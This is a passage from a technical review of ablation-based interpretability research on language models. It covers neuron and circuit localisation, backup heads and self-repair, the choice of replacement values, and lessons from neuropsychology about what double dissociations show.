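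The approach worked much less well for reasoning. AlKhamissi and colleagues looked for reasoning units by comparing hard and easy arithmetic, removed the top 1%, and tested the models on a multiple-choice version of MATH. If these units supported demanding thought, removing them should have hurt performance more on harder problems, but this was clear in only three of ten models.

*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, had more discouraging results. It tested models with 3 to 90 billion parameters and, as a control, also removed the units that the localiser ranked lowest. This lowered MATH scores significantly more than removing the supposed reasoning units did. The units found with arithmetic also mattered more for questions about people's false beliefs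 than the units found with stories about false beliefs did. A unit that is more active during hard arithmetic may be responding to larger numbers, and the model may not need it to calculate.

Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, doubt even the language result. They argue that a method based on activation differences will tend to pick the few very large entries of the residual stream, whose removal harms a model on any task. This objection seems too strong, because the t-value divides each difference by the unit's variation, so a unit doesn't rank higher just for being large. But the method could still select large units, and comparing the selected units with random ones of similar size would show whether size explains the harm.

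### Neurons that respond to a change in the problem

Han, Andreas and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models*, chose neurons by their effect on the answer. (A neuron here is one entry of the expanded vector inside an MLP.) They built 46 tasks from pairs of nearly identical problems with different answers, such as 86 + 15 and 86 + 16. Each neuron $i$ received the score

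$$a_i=\big(z_i^{\text{original}}-z_i^{\text{alternative}}\big)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal L}{\partial z_i}$$

where $z_i$ is the neuron's value just before the answer and $\mathcal L$ measures how strongly the model prefers the original problem's answer to the alternative's. A neuron scores highly only if it reacts to the change in the problem and the answer depends on that reaction.

For each task, Han and colleagues took the top 0.1% of neurons, between about 1,300 and 2,500 per model. They then gave the model a different task and replaced these neurons' values with their values from the alternative version of the new problem. The table shows the average loss of accuracy, in percentage points, across six models with 24 to 123 billion parameters.

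| Neurons chosen on | Loss on other tasks of the same kind | Loss on tasks of other kinds |
|---|---|---|
| Language (mostly grammar) | 20.4 | under 0.5 |
| Formal reasoning (arithmetic, logic, code) | 32.0 | 3.0 |
| Physical reasoning | 16.0 | 4.1 |
| Social reasoning | 7.9 | 2.0 |

The first two rows amount to a double dissociation between language and formal reasoning, which the pruning and layer-removal experiments did not provide. Zeroing the neurons gave similar results, so the effect doesn't depend on the values Han and colleagues inserted. The neurons for all three kinds of reasoning were concentrated in the same middle-to-late layers. This may be why removing whole layers separates abilities so poorly, since each of these layers contains neurons for several of them.

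GPT-2, which couldn't solve the reasoning tasks, served as a further control. Its neurons showed a division between language and everything else, but not between the kinds of reasoning. If the division between kinds of reasoning in the larger models came only from differences in vocabulary between the tasks, GPT-2 should have shown it too.

The formal-reasoning neurons may not do the reasoning themselves. The model always had to answer straight away, and many answers were numbers, so neurons that help write the right number could serve both arithmetic and code without doing the calculation in either. The grouping also fits poorly with Merullo and colleagues' edit, which damaged arithmetic but spared logic puzzles. Both results could hold if arithmetic shares some neurons with logic but also needs others. None of the 46 tasks tests recall of a fact such as a country's capital, so the study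 can't show whether reasoning and factual recall use different neurons.

"Modular" is also a rather strong word for the overlaps. Han and colleagues divided the number of neurons on both tasks' lists by the number on at least one list, and got 12.9% for tasks of the same kind and 3.0% for tasks of different kinds. Two lists of equal length would then share roughly 23% and 6% of their neurons, respectively, so even two tasks of the same kind had mostly different lists.

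### Does the part work alone?

All of these experiments test whether a small part is necessary by removing it. Hanna and colleagues also tested whether a small part is sufficient, by looking for circuits. They define a circuit as a small set of connections between heads and MLPs that preserves a model's behaviour on a task when every other connection carries information from a different prompt.

One of their prompts is "The war lasted from the year 1842 to the year 18", which the model should continue with a number above 42. They ran the model on this prompt but gave every connection outside the circuit the values from a second prompt, in which the war starts in 1801. They then calculated

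$$F=\frac{m_C-m_\emptyset}{m-m_\emptyset}$$

where $m$ is the intact model's preference for correct continuations, $m_C$ is its preference when only the circuit receives the original prompt, and $m_\emptyset$ is its preference when nothing does. If these are 0.8, 0.65 and −0.2, for example, $F$ is 0.85, so the circuit restores 85% of the lost preference. Hanna and colleagues estimated each connection's effect and looked for the smallest set of top-ranked connections that reached this level.

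They did this for ten tasks in five models with 2 to 8 billion parameters. The circuit for making a verb agree with its subject contained 0.7% of the connections on average, and the circuit for recalling the colour of an object contained 3%. Circuits for the five grammar and vocabulary tasks overlapped only slightly more with one another (a median of 0.15) than with circuits for recalling facts, tracking objects or comparing years (0.11). However, the grammar and vocabulary circuits performed better on each other's tasks than on the other tasks.

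This result looks less modular than Han and colleagues', perhaps because of the choice of tasks. Han and colleagues counted adding two numbers and adding three as separate tasks, and tasks that similar are bound to share neurons. Hanna and colleagues classed only one of their tasks, comparing years, as formal reasoning.

The circuits are sufficient only in a narrow sense. The two prompts about the war differ in only one number, 1842 or 1801. The circuit needs to carry only the information that distinguishes them, because the rest of the network still supplies everything the prompts share, including the fact that a year should come next.

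### Can a search create the ability it finds?

Another way to find a sufficient part is to let training choose it. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* describes a method called subnetwork probing, which leaves a model's weights $\phi$ fixed and trains a mask $Z$ that switches each weight on or off. As *Analyzing the Inner Workings of Transformers in Compositional Generalization* (2025) sets it out, the training minimises

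$$\frac{1}{|D|}\sum_{(x,y)\in D}\mathbb{E}\big[L\big(f(x;\phi\odot Z),\,y\big)\big]+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}\lVert Z\rVert_0$$

The first term is the masked model's error on the task, and the second is a charge of $\lambda$ for every weight that stays on. Gradient descent can't adjust a plain on–off switch, because a tiny change to the switch has no effect. During training each switch is therefore partly random:

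$$S_i=\sigma\!\left(\frac1\beta\Big(\log\frac{U_i}{1-U_i}+\theta_i\Big)\right),\qquad Z_i=\min\big(1,\max(0,\,1.2\,S_i-0.1)\big)$$

Here $U_i$ is a random number between 0 and 1, $\sigma$ maps its input into the same range, $\beta$ sets how gradual the switch is, and $\theta_i$ is the parameter that training adjusts. The weight is fully off when $S_i$ is below 1/12 and fully on when it is above 11/12. After training, a threshold turns every mask value into 0 or 1. Voita and colleagues used similar random gates to prune heads.

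However, such a search may build an ability that the model didn't have. A network with $n$ weights contains $2^n$ subnetworks, and some of them may do the task by luck. *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* (2019) searched an untrained image classifier, a Wide ResNet-50 with its initial random weights. It found a subnetwork that was smaller than a trained ResNet-34 and equally accurate on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition.

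The same objection applies to transformers. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) created several layers by applying different masks to one layer of random weights. The resulting model scored 29.45 BLEU on a standard translation test. When they added word vectors from a trained model, the score rose to 34.14, or 98% of a fully trained small transformer's score. So finding a subnetwork that can do a task on its own doesn't show that the original model did the task that way, or could do it at all.

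One way to test whether a search has found something the model learned is to run the same search on a model that can't have learned the task. *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks* (2021) does this with models whose weights have been reset. The search should reach high accuracy on the trained model and low accuracy on the reset ones. The paper also compares searches by complexity, the number of bits needed to write down what the search learned. A mask that switches whole groups of weights on or off takes fewer bits than one that switches each weight separately, and it gives the search less freedom to build something new.

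This control shows that training contributed something, but a trained model has many useful parts that a random one lacks, and a search might combine them into an ability the model never uses. It therefore helps to also remove the subnetwork from the intact model and see whether the model loses the ability. This objection applies less to MathNeuro and to Han and colleagues' method, because they rank weights or neurons by a fixed formula and then damage the model, rather than training a mask to succeed at the task.

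### Transformers trained to be sparse

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) trained small transformers on Python code. After every training step, they kept only the largest weights in each matrix and set the rest to zero. The sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000. Each neuron then has only a few connections, which makes it harder for the model to spread one concept over many neurons.

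Gao and colleagues wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two continuations, such as a single or a double quotation mark at the end of a string. For each task they trained a mask over the nodes, which are single neurons, attention channels, and the points where a module reads or writes one entry of the residual stream. The mask kept as few nodes as possible while holding the loss at 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. They froze the other nodes at their average values over the training data.

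Freezing nodes this way is a harder test than inserting values from a paired prompt, because it also removes information the two prompts share. In one task, the model has to remember whether a Python variable holds a string or a set. The variable has the same name in both prompts, so swapping node values between them would have missed the part of the circuit that copies the name.

On average, the circuits had about one sixteenth as many connections as those in ordinary dense models that predicted code equally well. Deleting a circuit's nodes from an otherwise intact sparse model severely damaged the model's performance on the task. The circuits are therefore necessary and, by this test, sufficient.

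The circuit for closing a string has 12 nodes and 9 connections. One neuron in the first MLP activates at any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. A later attention head uses the first neuron's signal to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's signal to the end of the string, where it determines the closing mark.

Another circuit determines whether the model closes a list with one bracket or two. An attention head averages a signal for opening brackets over all the preceding text, and the circuit uses this average as a measure of nesting depth. Gao and colleagues realised that the average would shrink in a long list, and predicted that the model would close long nested lists with too few brackets. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is a good answer to the worry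 that a search can create abilities, because the researchers used the circuit to predict an error by the whole model on inputs that the search hadn't used.

The evidence is limited even for these small models. Gao and colleagues studied three circuits in detail, chosen because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each, including time removing unnecessary nodes by hand. They also readjusted the pruned models' output scores before measuring the loss. In early tests, the circuits did worse when the other nodes took values drawn at random from ordinary text, which is a stricter test than freezing them at their averages.

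Extending the method to ordinary models is harder still. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, and Gao and colleagues don't expect them ever to catch up. The sparsity may also create the separation that the search finds. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that many single weights in such models have an understandable role, far more than in dense ones. However, the weight components that Bushnaq and colleagues found by decomposition come from a model trained in the usual way. None of the 20 tasks is nearly as hard as a GSM8K problem. The circuit for tracking a variable's type, which takes two steps, was already harder to untangle than the one for quotation marks.

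Gao and colleagues also trained a sparse model alongside a four-layer dense one, with "bridges" that translate the internal vectors of one into those of the other. They then took a double-quoted string, changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark, and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quotation mark. A similar change to a signal for lines that should end in a colon had a weaker effect. The dense model evidently represents these distinctions in a form that a bridge can access, but the experiment doesn't show that it handles them with an equally small circuit.

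## Why can removing a part that matters change nothing?

Suppose that two attention heads, A and B, can each supply the answer to a question, and the model needs only one of them. Removing A costs nothing because B is still there, and removing B costs nothing because A is. Removing both costs all 100 points. If $D$ is the number of points lost, the interaction between the heads is the joint effect minus the sum of the single effects:

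$$I(A,B) = D(A,B) - D(A) - D(B)$$

The table compares this case with one where the heads form a chain, so B can use only A's output.

| Removed | Points lost if either head suffices | Points lost if the heads form a chain |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 100 |
| A and B | 100 | 100 |
| Interaction | +100 | −100 |

A researcher who removes one head at a time sees only the first two rows. In the first case, A and B both score zero, the same as a head that does nothing. A pruning method that deleted the lowest-scoring heads would delete both, and the model would lose the ability.

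A more sophisticated score doesn't necessarily help if it is computed only from the intact model. Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Conditional Co-Ablation* that a backup and a useless component can have the same activation, gradient and single-removal effect, in which case any score built from these three quantities will be the same for both.

### Backup heads

*Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) found real backups while tracing how GPT-2 small completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". Three "name mover" heads attend to "Mary" and copy it to the output. The researchers measured the difference between the two names' logits, the scores tokens get before the softmax turns them into probabilities. To their surprise, knocking out all three name movers reduced this difference by only 5%.

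Eight other heads had taken over. In the intact model, four of them already behaved much like name movers, but two attended equally to both names, one favoured the wrong name, and one seemed to copy the subjects of clauses. So a backup doesn't have to be a copy of the part it replaces.

Gong and colleagues repeated the removal with their own prompts, and the difference fell from 2.57 to 2.29, while the eight backups roughly tripled their contribution, from 0.57 to 1.68. Holding the backups at their normal outputs after removing the name movers lowered the difference by a further 0.57, which confirms that the backups' response was making up for some of the loss. Removing name movers and backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

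The MLPs of GPT-2 small showed a similar pattern. The model could do the task without any one of them except the first, but not without all the later ones. This is weaker evidence of redundancy, since losing eleven of twelve MLPs would probably ruin almost any task. (Nervous systems are redundant too: Mizusaki and O'Donnell (2021), in *Neural circuit function redundancy in brain disorders*, describe mice whose altered synapses leave a neuron's response unchanged.)

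### Direct and total effects

The *direct effect* of a component is how much its own output adds to the correct token's logit, with everything else held at its normal value. The *total effect* is the change in that logit when the component is removed and the later layers respond. One would expect the total effect to be larger, because removing a component should also disrupt those that depend on it.

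McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, found that later layers partly compensated for the loss of most attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Google DeepMind model. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as one about the sport that Honus Wagner played, and replaced one attention layer's output with its output on a different prompt. Often a single later attention layer then contributed more than usual. Late MLPs, which normally lower the leading token's logit, also lowered it less. Around the middle layers, where the effect was strongest, these two changes together restored about 70% of the lost logit.

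In the case of the MLPs, nothing has taken over the missing part's job. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, illustrate this with a component that adds 1 to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting 0.7. Deleting the first also stops the subtraction, so the logit falls by only 0.3. They define

$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

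where DE is the removed head's direct effect. In this example the logit changes by −0.3 and the direct effect by −1, which makes 0.7 of self-repair.

Rushing and Nanda removed single heads from several families of models, with up to 7 billion parameters, as the models processed ordinary text. Many heads in the later layers showed self-repair, but it was rarely complete and varied greatly from token to token, even for the same head. On some tokens, removing the head improved the prediction. So researchers can't correct single-removal scores by multiplying them by a fixed factor.

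The last normalisation causes some of the repair, without any head or MLP responding. It divides the residual stream by a number proportional to the stream's length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, so dividing by the smaller number leaves everything else larger, including the other contributions in favour of the right token. Rushing and Nanda estimate that this alone makes up for about 30% of a head's direct effect, though they had to cap extreme values to get an average. Zeroing a head shortened the stream more reliably than replacing its output with its output on other text, so the apparent amount of repair depends partly on the type of ablation.

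### Do larger models repair themselves more?

On the task with the two names, larger models seem to compensate less for disabled heads. In *When Bigger Becomes Brittle*, Gupta, Kukreja and colleagues (2026) compared six Pythia models that had seen the same training text in the same order. In each model, they disabled enough of the heads that fetch the right name to remove about 0.8 logits of direct contribution. They then repeated the test while holding selected backup heads, and heads that normally suppress the leading name, at their normal outputs.

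| Model | Direct contribution removed | Fall in the logit difference | Fall with both groups held fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-410M | 0.80 | −0.07 | 0.73 |
| Pythia-1B | 0.80 | −0.23 | 0.82 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 0.76 | −0.03 | 0.46 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 1.77 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 0.83 | 0.56 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-12B | 0.85 | 0.58 | 1.02 |

The three smallest models did slightly better after the damage. In the three largest, 54% to 68% of the loss reached the output, though the response of other heads reduced the harm there too. One reason for the difference is that the small models suppress the right name more before the damage (by 1.1 logits in the 410M model and 0.2 in the 12B one), so they can gain more when that suppression weakens. Rounding the weights of the name-fetching heads to 4 bits gave a similar trend, with 55% of the lost contribution reaching the output in the smallest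 model and 91% in the largest.

If this holds for other tasks, removing one part at a time should miss fewer important parts in large models than in GPT-2 small. But all these results concern one kind of sentence, and the largest model tested has 12 billion parameters.

Nepal and colleagues found critical layers that mattered much less for trivia than for mathematics. But McGrath and colleagues measured 70% compensation in factual recall, so facts may depend on those same layers and have better backups. Partial compensation may also be enough for a short answer but not for a long solution. Removing layers in pairs and retesting trivia would help show whether recall really needs the critical layers less.

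### Is the compensation learned?

*Interpretability in the Wild* suggested that dropout was responsible. Dropout switches off random parts of a network during training, which would reward a model for having backups. However, McGrath and colleagues studied a model trained without dropout. They conjecture that training itself may occasionally break components and so have the same effect, but have no direct evidence for this.

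Rushing and Nanda propose that many heads can do the same job, and that the first one to do it leaves a signal that the job is done. If that head is removed, the signal is missing and a later head does the job instead. As evidence, they report that the backup heads in GPT-2 small start copying names when they receive the residual stream that the name movers normally read. Self-repair would then be a by-product of how layers share work in an undamaged model. They also note that some heads, such as those that continue a repeated sequence, don't seem to have backups.

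Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, make a stronger claim, that nothing switches on at all. They asked four instruction-tuned models of 7 to 9 billion parameters whether short statements were true. In each model, one or two MLP neurons carried more than half of the verdict. Every statement had a partner with the opposite truth value, so the researchers could turn the neuron's signal up or down by degrees. If $m$ is the midpoint of the neuron's values on the two statements, and $\Delta$ is the partner's value minus its own, then setting the neuron to $v$ amounts to a dose of

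$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{\Delta}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron as it was, 0 removes the information about truth, and −1 gives it the partner's value. The contribution of another component $r$ further along the network then followed a straight line,

$$E_r = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r\,\lambda$$

for 68 of the 81 components tested. In 52 of these $\gamma_r$ was negative, so the component worked against the neuron and did so less as the neuron's signal weakened. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the response at doses in between, with a median error of 9% of the response's range. A backup that waited for a failure would have stayed flat and then risen. Normalisation explained at most 4.5% of the responses that they checked, far less than in the earlier work, perhaps because changing one neuron's value hardly shortens the stream.

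The straight line is good evidence against a sudden switch in these models, but only for one-word verdicts, and the researchers chose components whose weights favour or suppress words related to truth. The result for GPT-2 small is mixed, with seven of the ten heads they could test in the name circuit following the law.

Layers often oppose each other in intact models. Patrawala, Feng and colleagues (2026) found in *LLM Layers Immediately Correct Each Other* that in five of seven model families, each layer tends to undo part of what the previous layer wrote. When they doubled a layer's output, the next layer opposed it more. When they removed the output, the next layer often added something similar, especially early in the network. OLMo 7B showed no consistent cancellation after 5% of its training but clear signs of it after 21%, so the cancellation is learned. The compensation for a removed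 layer may still be incidental, since no layer is missing in normal use. Cancellation also can't explain all self-repair, because it is absent from GPT-2, the family in which researchers found the backup heads.

### Layers in the wrong order

Whole layers can also look dispensable when removed one at a time. In *The Remarkable Robustness of LLMs*, Lad, Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) deleted single layers from GPT-2 and Pythia models and, in a second test, swapped neighbouring layers. The models kept 72% to 95% of their original accuracy at predicting the next token. Deleting or swapping the first layer was catastrophic, but the middle layers tolerated both changes, and swapping two of them did less harm than deleting one. The test text was a general collection of documents, where many tokens are easy to guess, so the scores show little about reasoning.

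In *Transformer Layers as Painters*, Sun, Pickett and colleagues (2024) made larger changes and compared their effects across tasks. Without retraining Llama-2-7B, they left its first and last layers alone and skipped the middle ones, ran them in reverse order, shuffled them, or ran them side by side on the same input and averaged the results. Scores generally fell gradually as more layers were affected. GSM8K and ARC, a test of school science, fell fastest under most of the changes, while HellaSwag and WinoGrande, which test common sense, held up better. When the layers ran side by side, every test except GSM8K declined gradually.

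This fits the idea that the layers must run in sequence for mathematics, because layers run in parallel can't use each other's results. GSM8K also requires a written solution, and multiple-choice tests can hide damage, but this difference in format can't explain the drop on ARC, which is also multiple-choice.

Sun, Pickett and colleagues found that running the middle layers backwards or in random order did less harm than skipping them. The layers must therefore contribute something even when their input comes from the wrong layer, so a small loss after deleting one doesn't mean that it did nothing. Replacing the middle layers with copies of the central one did the most damage, and the researchers conclude that the layers have different functions. This evidence is weaker, since applying one layer repeatedly may push the residual stream far outside its normal range.

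### How to find the parts that single removals miss

Measuring direct effects is the remedy that needs the least compute, since it requires only a normal run of the model. It detects a head that writes the answer even if another head would take over if that head were removed. But it misses backups that are inactive in the intact model, as well as most early layers. McGrath and colleagues found that ablating early layers had large total effects even though those layers had almost no direct effect.

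Researchers can find backups by removing parts in groups. The method of Gong and colleagues starts from a set of heads already known to matter. It measures the effect of removing each remaining head, both with the known set in place and with it removed, and ranks the heads by how much the effect grows. In GPT-2 small, it ranked a documented backup above another head 94% of the time, compared with 67% for the best score computed from the intact model and 50% for chance. When they started from the wrong three heads, chosen so that removing them did similar damage, the figure dropped to 40%. The method therefore depends on a good starting set, and removing parts one at a time can't identify one if every part looks useless by itself, as with A and B.

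Repeating a removal at several doses also guards against misjudging a neuron from a single dose. Suppose a neuron has the value 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner, so its neutral value is 2. Setting it to zero is then a dose of −2 for the true statement, which pushes the model towards the wrong verdict, and a dose of +2 for the false statement, which strengthens the right one. Averaged over both statements, the effects partly cancel, and the neuron looks less important than it is. The dose can also change the interaction. In models where two neurons carried the verdict, Ahmad and colleagues found that slightly weakening both changed the other components by more than the sum of the changes from weakening each alone.

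The cost of removing groups rises steeply with their size. Llama-2-7B has 32 layers, which form 496 pairs, so testing every pair is feasible. GPT-2 small has 144 heads:

| Heads removed together | Number of combinations |
|---|---|
| 1 | 144 |
| 2 | 10,296 |
| 3 | 487,344 |
| 11 | about 9 million billion |

There are eleven name movers and backups combined. Removing heads in pairs isn't always enough to show that they matter, because if three heads can each supply the answer, removing any two changes nothing. Gong and colleagues avoid most of the computation of testing combinations by fixing the first set, so each candidate needs only two extra runs.

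*Interpretability in the Wild* tested whether its circuit was complete by removing the same heads from the circuit and from the whole model, then comparing what was left. It could test only a sample of the possible sets of heads. When the sets were random, or contained all the heads of one type, the circuit and the model behaved alike. A search that added one head at a time to make the gap as large as possible found sets that left their logit differences up to 3.09 apart, or 87% of the intact model's logit difference. Most of those sets mixed heads from several categories, so researchers would have been unlikely to think of testing them.

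## Why can removing a part break a task that the part does not perform?

A blown fuse stops a bakery from making bread, even though the fuse does no baking. Similarly, when a task fails after a part is removed, a researcher can wrongly credit that part with work that other parts did. This error makes parts look more important, or more specialised, than they are. Backups cause the opposite error by making important parts look idle.

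### What goes in the empty place?

When a part is removed, some value must replace its output to the later layers, and that value can itself do harm. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (Li and Janson, 2024) distinguishes two kinds of harm. *Deletion* is the loss of information that the part carried about the prompt, and it is the only kind that reflects what the part contributed. *Spoofing* is the introduction of false information. The replacement value may make the model treat the prompt as a different one, or it may conflict with the outputs of other parts and give the later layers a combination that never occurred in training.

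Suppose one entry of a head's output is 11 when the right name is Mary and 9 when it is John. Suppose also that both names are equally common and that the harm grows with the square of the entry's distance from its normal value.

| Replacement | Value inserted | Average squared distance |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0 | 101 |
| Output on a random prompt | 9 or 11 | 2 |
| Mean | 10 | 1 |

All three replacements remove the information about which name is right. Nearly all of the 101 comes from removing the 10 present on every prompt, which has nothing to do with choosing between the names. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025), a study of attention heads in reasoning models, splits a head's output into an average and a deviation that depends on the prompt. Zeroing removes both, while inserting the mean removes only the deviation. The paper therefore treats a large effect from zeroing as evidence only that the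 model depends on the head when nothing replaces its output.

The same caution applies to layer removal, which deletes everything a layer adds, including its average contribution. Keeping that average as a constant and deleting only the rest would be a less disruptive test of whether, for example, Qwen's layer 23 computes anything for mathematics.

The mean isn't always safe either. If an entry is always 0 or 10, its mean of 5 is a value that the later layers have never received. Li and Janson therefore search for the constant that does the least harm:

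$$a^* = \arg\min_a\ \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\mathcal L\big(M_a(x),\,M(x)\big)\Big]$$

Here $M(x)$ is the intact model's output on prompt $x$, $M_a(x)$ is its output with the part's value fixed at $a$, and $\mathcal L$ measures how far apart the two are. The search for $a$ starts from the mean and adjusts it by gradient descent. No replacement chosen without regard to the prompt can do less harm on average than the best fixed value, because the harm from a random replacement is an average of the harms from single values, and an average can't be lower than its lowest member.

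They tested this *optimal ablation* on GPT-2 small, using sentences in which the model has to supply the right one of two names. For comparison, they used a counterfactual method, which replaces the part's output with its output on the same sentence with other names. The middle column gives the harm from optimal ablation as a share of the harm from each other replacement method, for the median head or MLP.

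| Replacement | Harm that remains with the optimal constant | Rank correlation with the counterfactual method |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Output on a random prompt | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Mean | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Optimal constant | 100% | 0.907 |

Zeroing made the median part look about nine times as important as replacing it with the optimal constant did. It also changed how the parts ranked in importance, so dividing every score by nine wouldn't correct it. The counterfactual method came much closer, since 88.9% of the harm it measured remained under the optimal constant. But it needs pairs of prompts that match almost word for word, which are hard to write for a page of algebra, though easy for two names.

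The choice of replacement values also affects tests of whether a circuit is sufficient for a task. Li and Janson looked for circuits of 1,000 connections that could do the naming task when constants or other values replaced everything else. With optimal constants, the best circuit's predictions differed from the intact model's by 62% less than with means, and by 88% less than with outputs from random prompts. A circuit can therefore fail such a test because the values replacing the rest of the network are misleading.

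Optimal ablation can err in the other direction, by understating a part's importance. Because the search fits the constant to one task, the constant can supply information that all the task's prompts share, such as the fact that a name comes next. A part that provides only this information will look unimportant, even if the model couldn't do the task without it. The search can also overfit a small set of prompts. *MIB* (2025), a benchmark for interpretability methods, guards against this by keeping the constant that does best on separate validation examples. For a part that matters to mathematics, reporting both zeroing and optimal ablation would be informative, because zeroing also removes what the part contributes on every prompt.

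### Parts that several tasks share

A gentle replacement doesn't help if the part is necessary for the task but does something much more general. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, show how badly this can mislead. They studied the processor of an early Atari games console, which engineers understand completely, as neuroscientists study a brain. In a simulation, they disabled its 3,510 transistors one at a time and checked whether Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall would each still start.

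Disabling 1,565 of the transistors had no effect, and disabling another 1,560 stopped all three games. Of the remaining 385, some stopped only one game and the rest stopped two. The transistors implement simple functions, such as adding binary digits, that aren't specific to any game. Jonas and Kording therefore call it "grossly misleading" to find "Donkey Kong transistors" in the chip, as the usual logic of lesion studies would. Presumably each game uses a slightly different mix of these functions as it starts, so a fault in one function may stop one game and not the others. With a hundred games instead of three, far fewer transistors would look specific to one.

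The chip differs from a transformer in ways that limit the comparison. Its designers deliberately made its parts general, and a game's content is in the game's program, not in the processor. A transformer's weights hold both general procedures and specific content, so some part may serve only arithmetic. The experiment shows that a selective failure does not reliably indicate a specialised part, but some transformers may still have such parts.

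Qwen's layer 23 is a mild example of the problem. Removing it led to mismatched brackets in program code, even though the layer had first looked specific to mathematics. Similarly, *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?* reports that ablating the five most important heads for a copying task did more harm than ablating almost any random set, even when the random heads came from the same layers. The ranking of all 144 heads was also nearly identical on the two halves of the data, with a rank correlation of 0.974. Yet the evidence that the five heads were specific to copying was not robust.

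Jonas and Kording suggest that they would have learned more from lesions if the processor had repeated a single mathematical operation. For language models, Shrestha and colleagues' one-digit sums come fairly close to repeating one operation.

### Harder tasks fail first

Some tasks fail before others under almost any damage, wherever it falls. Mathematics is especially exposed, because errors add up over the steps of a solution just as they do over its tokens. If each of $n$ steps succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, and the model never corrects a mistake, the whole solution succeeds with probability

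$$S = p^{\,n}$$

Suppose that some damage lowers the success rate of every single step from 99% to 90%:

| Steps needed | Solved before the damage | Solved after the damage | Points lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99% | 90% | 9 |
| 5 | 95% | 59% | 36 |
| 20 | 82% | 12% | 70 |

The same damage to each step would lower the score by 9 points on one-step questions and by 70 points on twenty-step problems. A researcher comparing the two could mistake this difference for a clear dissociation.

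If the damage only makes single steps less reliable, the logarithm of the score should fall in a straight line as problems get longer, since $\log S = n\log p$. If a damaged model does much worse on long problems than its results on short ones predict, it has probably also lost some ability to connect the steps. This test is only approximate, because real models sometimes correct their mistakes. Counting the correct equations within each solution, as Lim and colleagues did for pruned MLPs, measures the reliability of single steps more directly.

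Practice matters as well as length. Bullinaria, in *Connectionist Neuropsychology* (2005), trained a small network on items that followed a rule and items that didn't, some of them 20 times as frequent as others. When he damaged the network, the items it had learned first were generally the last to disappear. The pattern was much the same whether he removed units, removed connections or shrank all the weights.

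Damage makes some items fail before others because they start closer to failing. In this network, an output counts as correct when the summed input to a unit exceeds about 2.2. Suppose the sum is 10 for a well-learned item and 3 for a poorly learned one. Shrinking all the unit's incoming weights by 30% reduces these sums to 7 and 2.1, so only the poorly learned item fails, although both items use the same connections. Frequent exceptions stayed correct longer than rare items that followed the rule, so frequency could matter more than regularity.

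Networks like this one are tiny compared with language models, but the same principle may well apply to both. Rare facts were among the first things OLMo-2 lost when Merullo and colleagues removed flat directions from it. The model may store rare facts in separate directions, or it may have learned them less firmly than common ones. Comparing facts and sums that the intact model answers with equal confidence would help distinguish these explanations.

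### What does a double dissociation rule out?

Neuropsychologists have long preferred double dissociations for this reason: a difference in difficulty alone can't produce them. The evidence from two patients with reading disorders, cited by Bullinaria, shows the pattern:

| Patient | Abstract words read correctly | Concrete words read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| CAV | 55% | 36% |
| PW | 13% | 67% |

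CAV did better than PW on abstract words and worse on concrete ones. If both patients had lost part of a single resource that both kinds of word need, the one who had lost more should not have done better on either kind.

Some results resemble a double dissociation but fail this test. Suppose light damage leaves a model with 95% on recall and 70% on mathematics, while heavy damage leaves it with 10% on recall and 40% on mathematics. Mathematics is the weaker ability in the first case and recall in the second. But the lightly damaged model is better at both, so the amount of damage could explain the whole pattern. Bullinaria calls such cases resource artefacts. They can arise when one ability declines gradually and the other stays steady at first, then collapses, as MMLU accuracy does when researchers remove layers.

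Even a genuine crossover doesn't prove that a system has separate modules. Plaut's *Double dissociation without modularity* (1995) gives the best-known counterexample, a network that reads 40 words by way of their meanings. A word's spelling activates a set of semantic features, such as being soft or living outdoors. A group of "clean-up" units then helps the network settle on the right set before it produces the pronunciation. Concrete words have more features than abstract ones, so the network uses the clean-up units more when reading them.

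Removing connections between the spelling units and the next layer mainly impaired the network's processing of abstract words, while removing connections to the clean-up units mainly impaired its processing of concrete words. The network has no module for either kind of word. It uses both sets of connections for both kinds, but the two kinds depend on them to different degrees.

Bullinaria replies that the disagreement is mostly about the word "module", and that the double dissociation correctly shows that the two places contribute differently. This seems right, but it makes the conclusion considerably weaker. Researchers can infer from a double dissociation that two tasks depend unequally on the damaged parts, but not that each part serves only one task.

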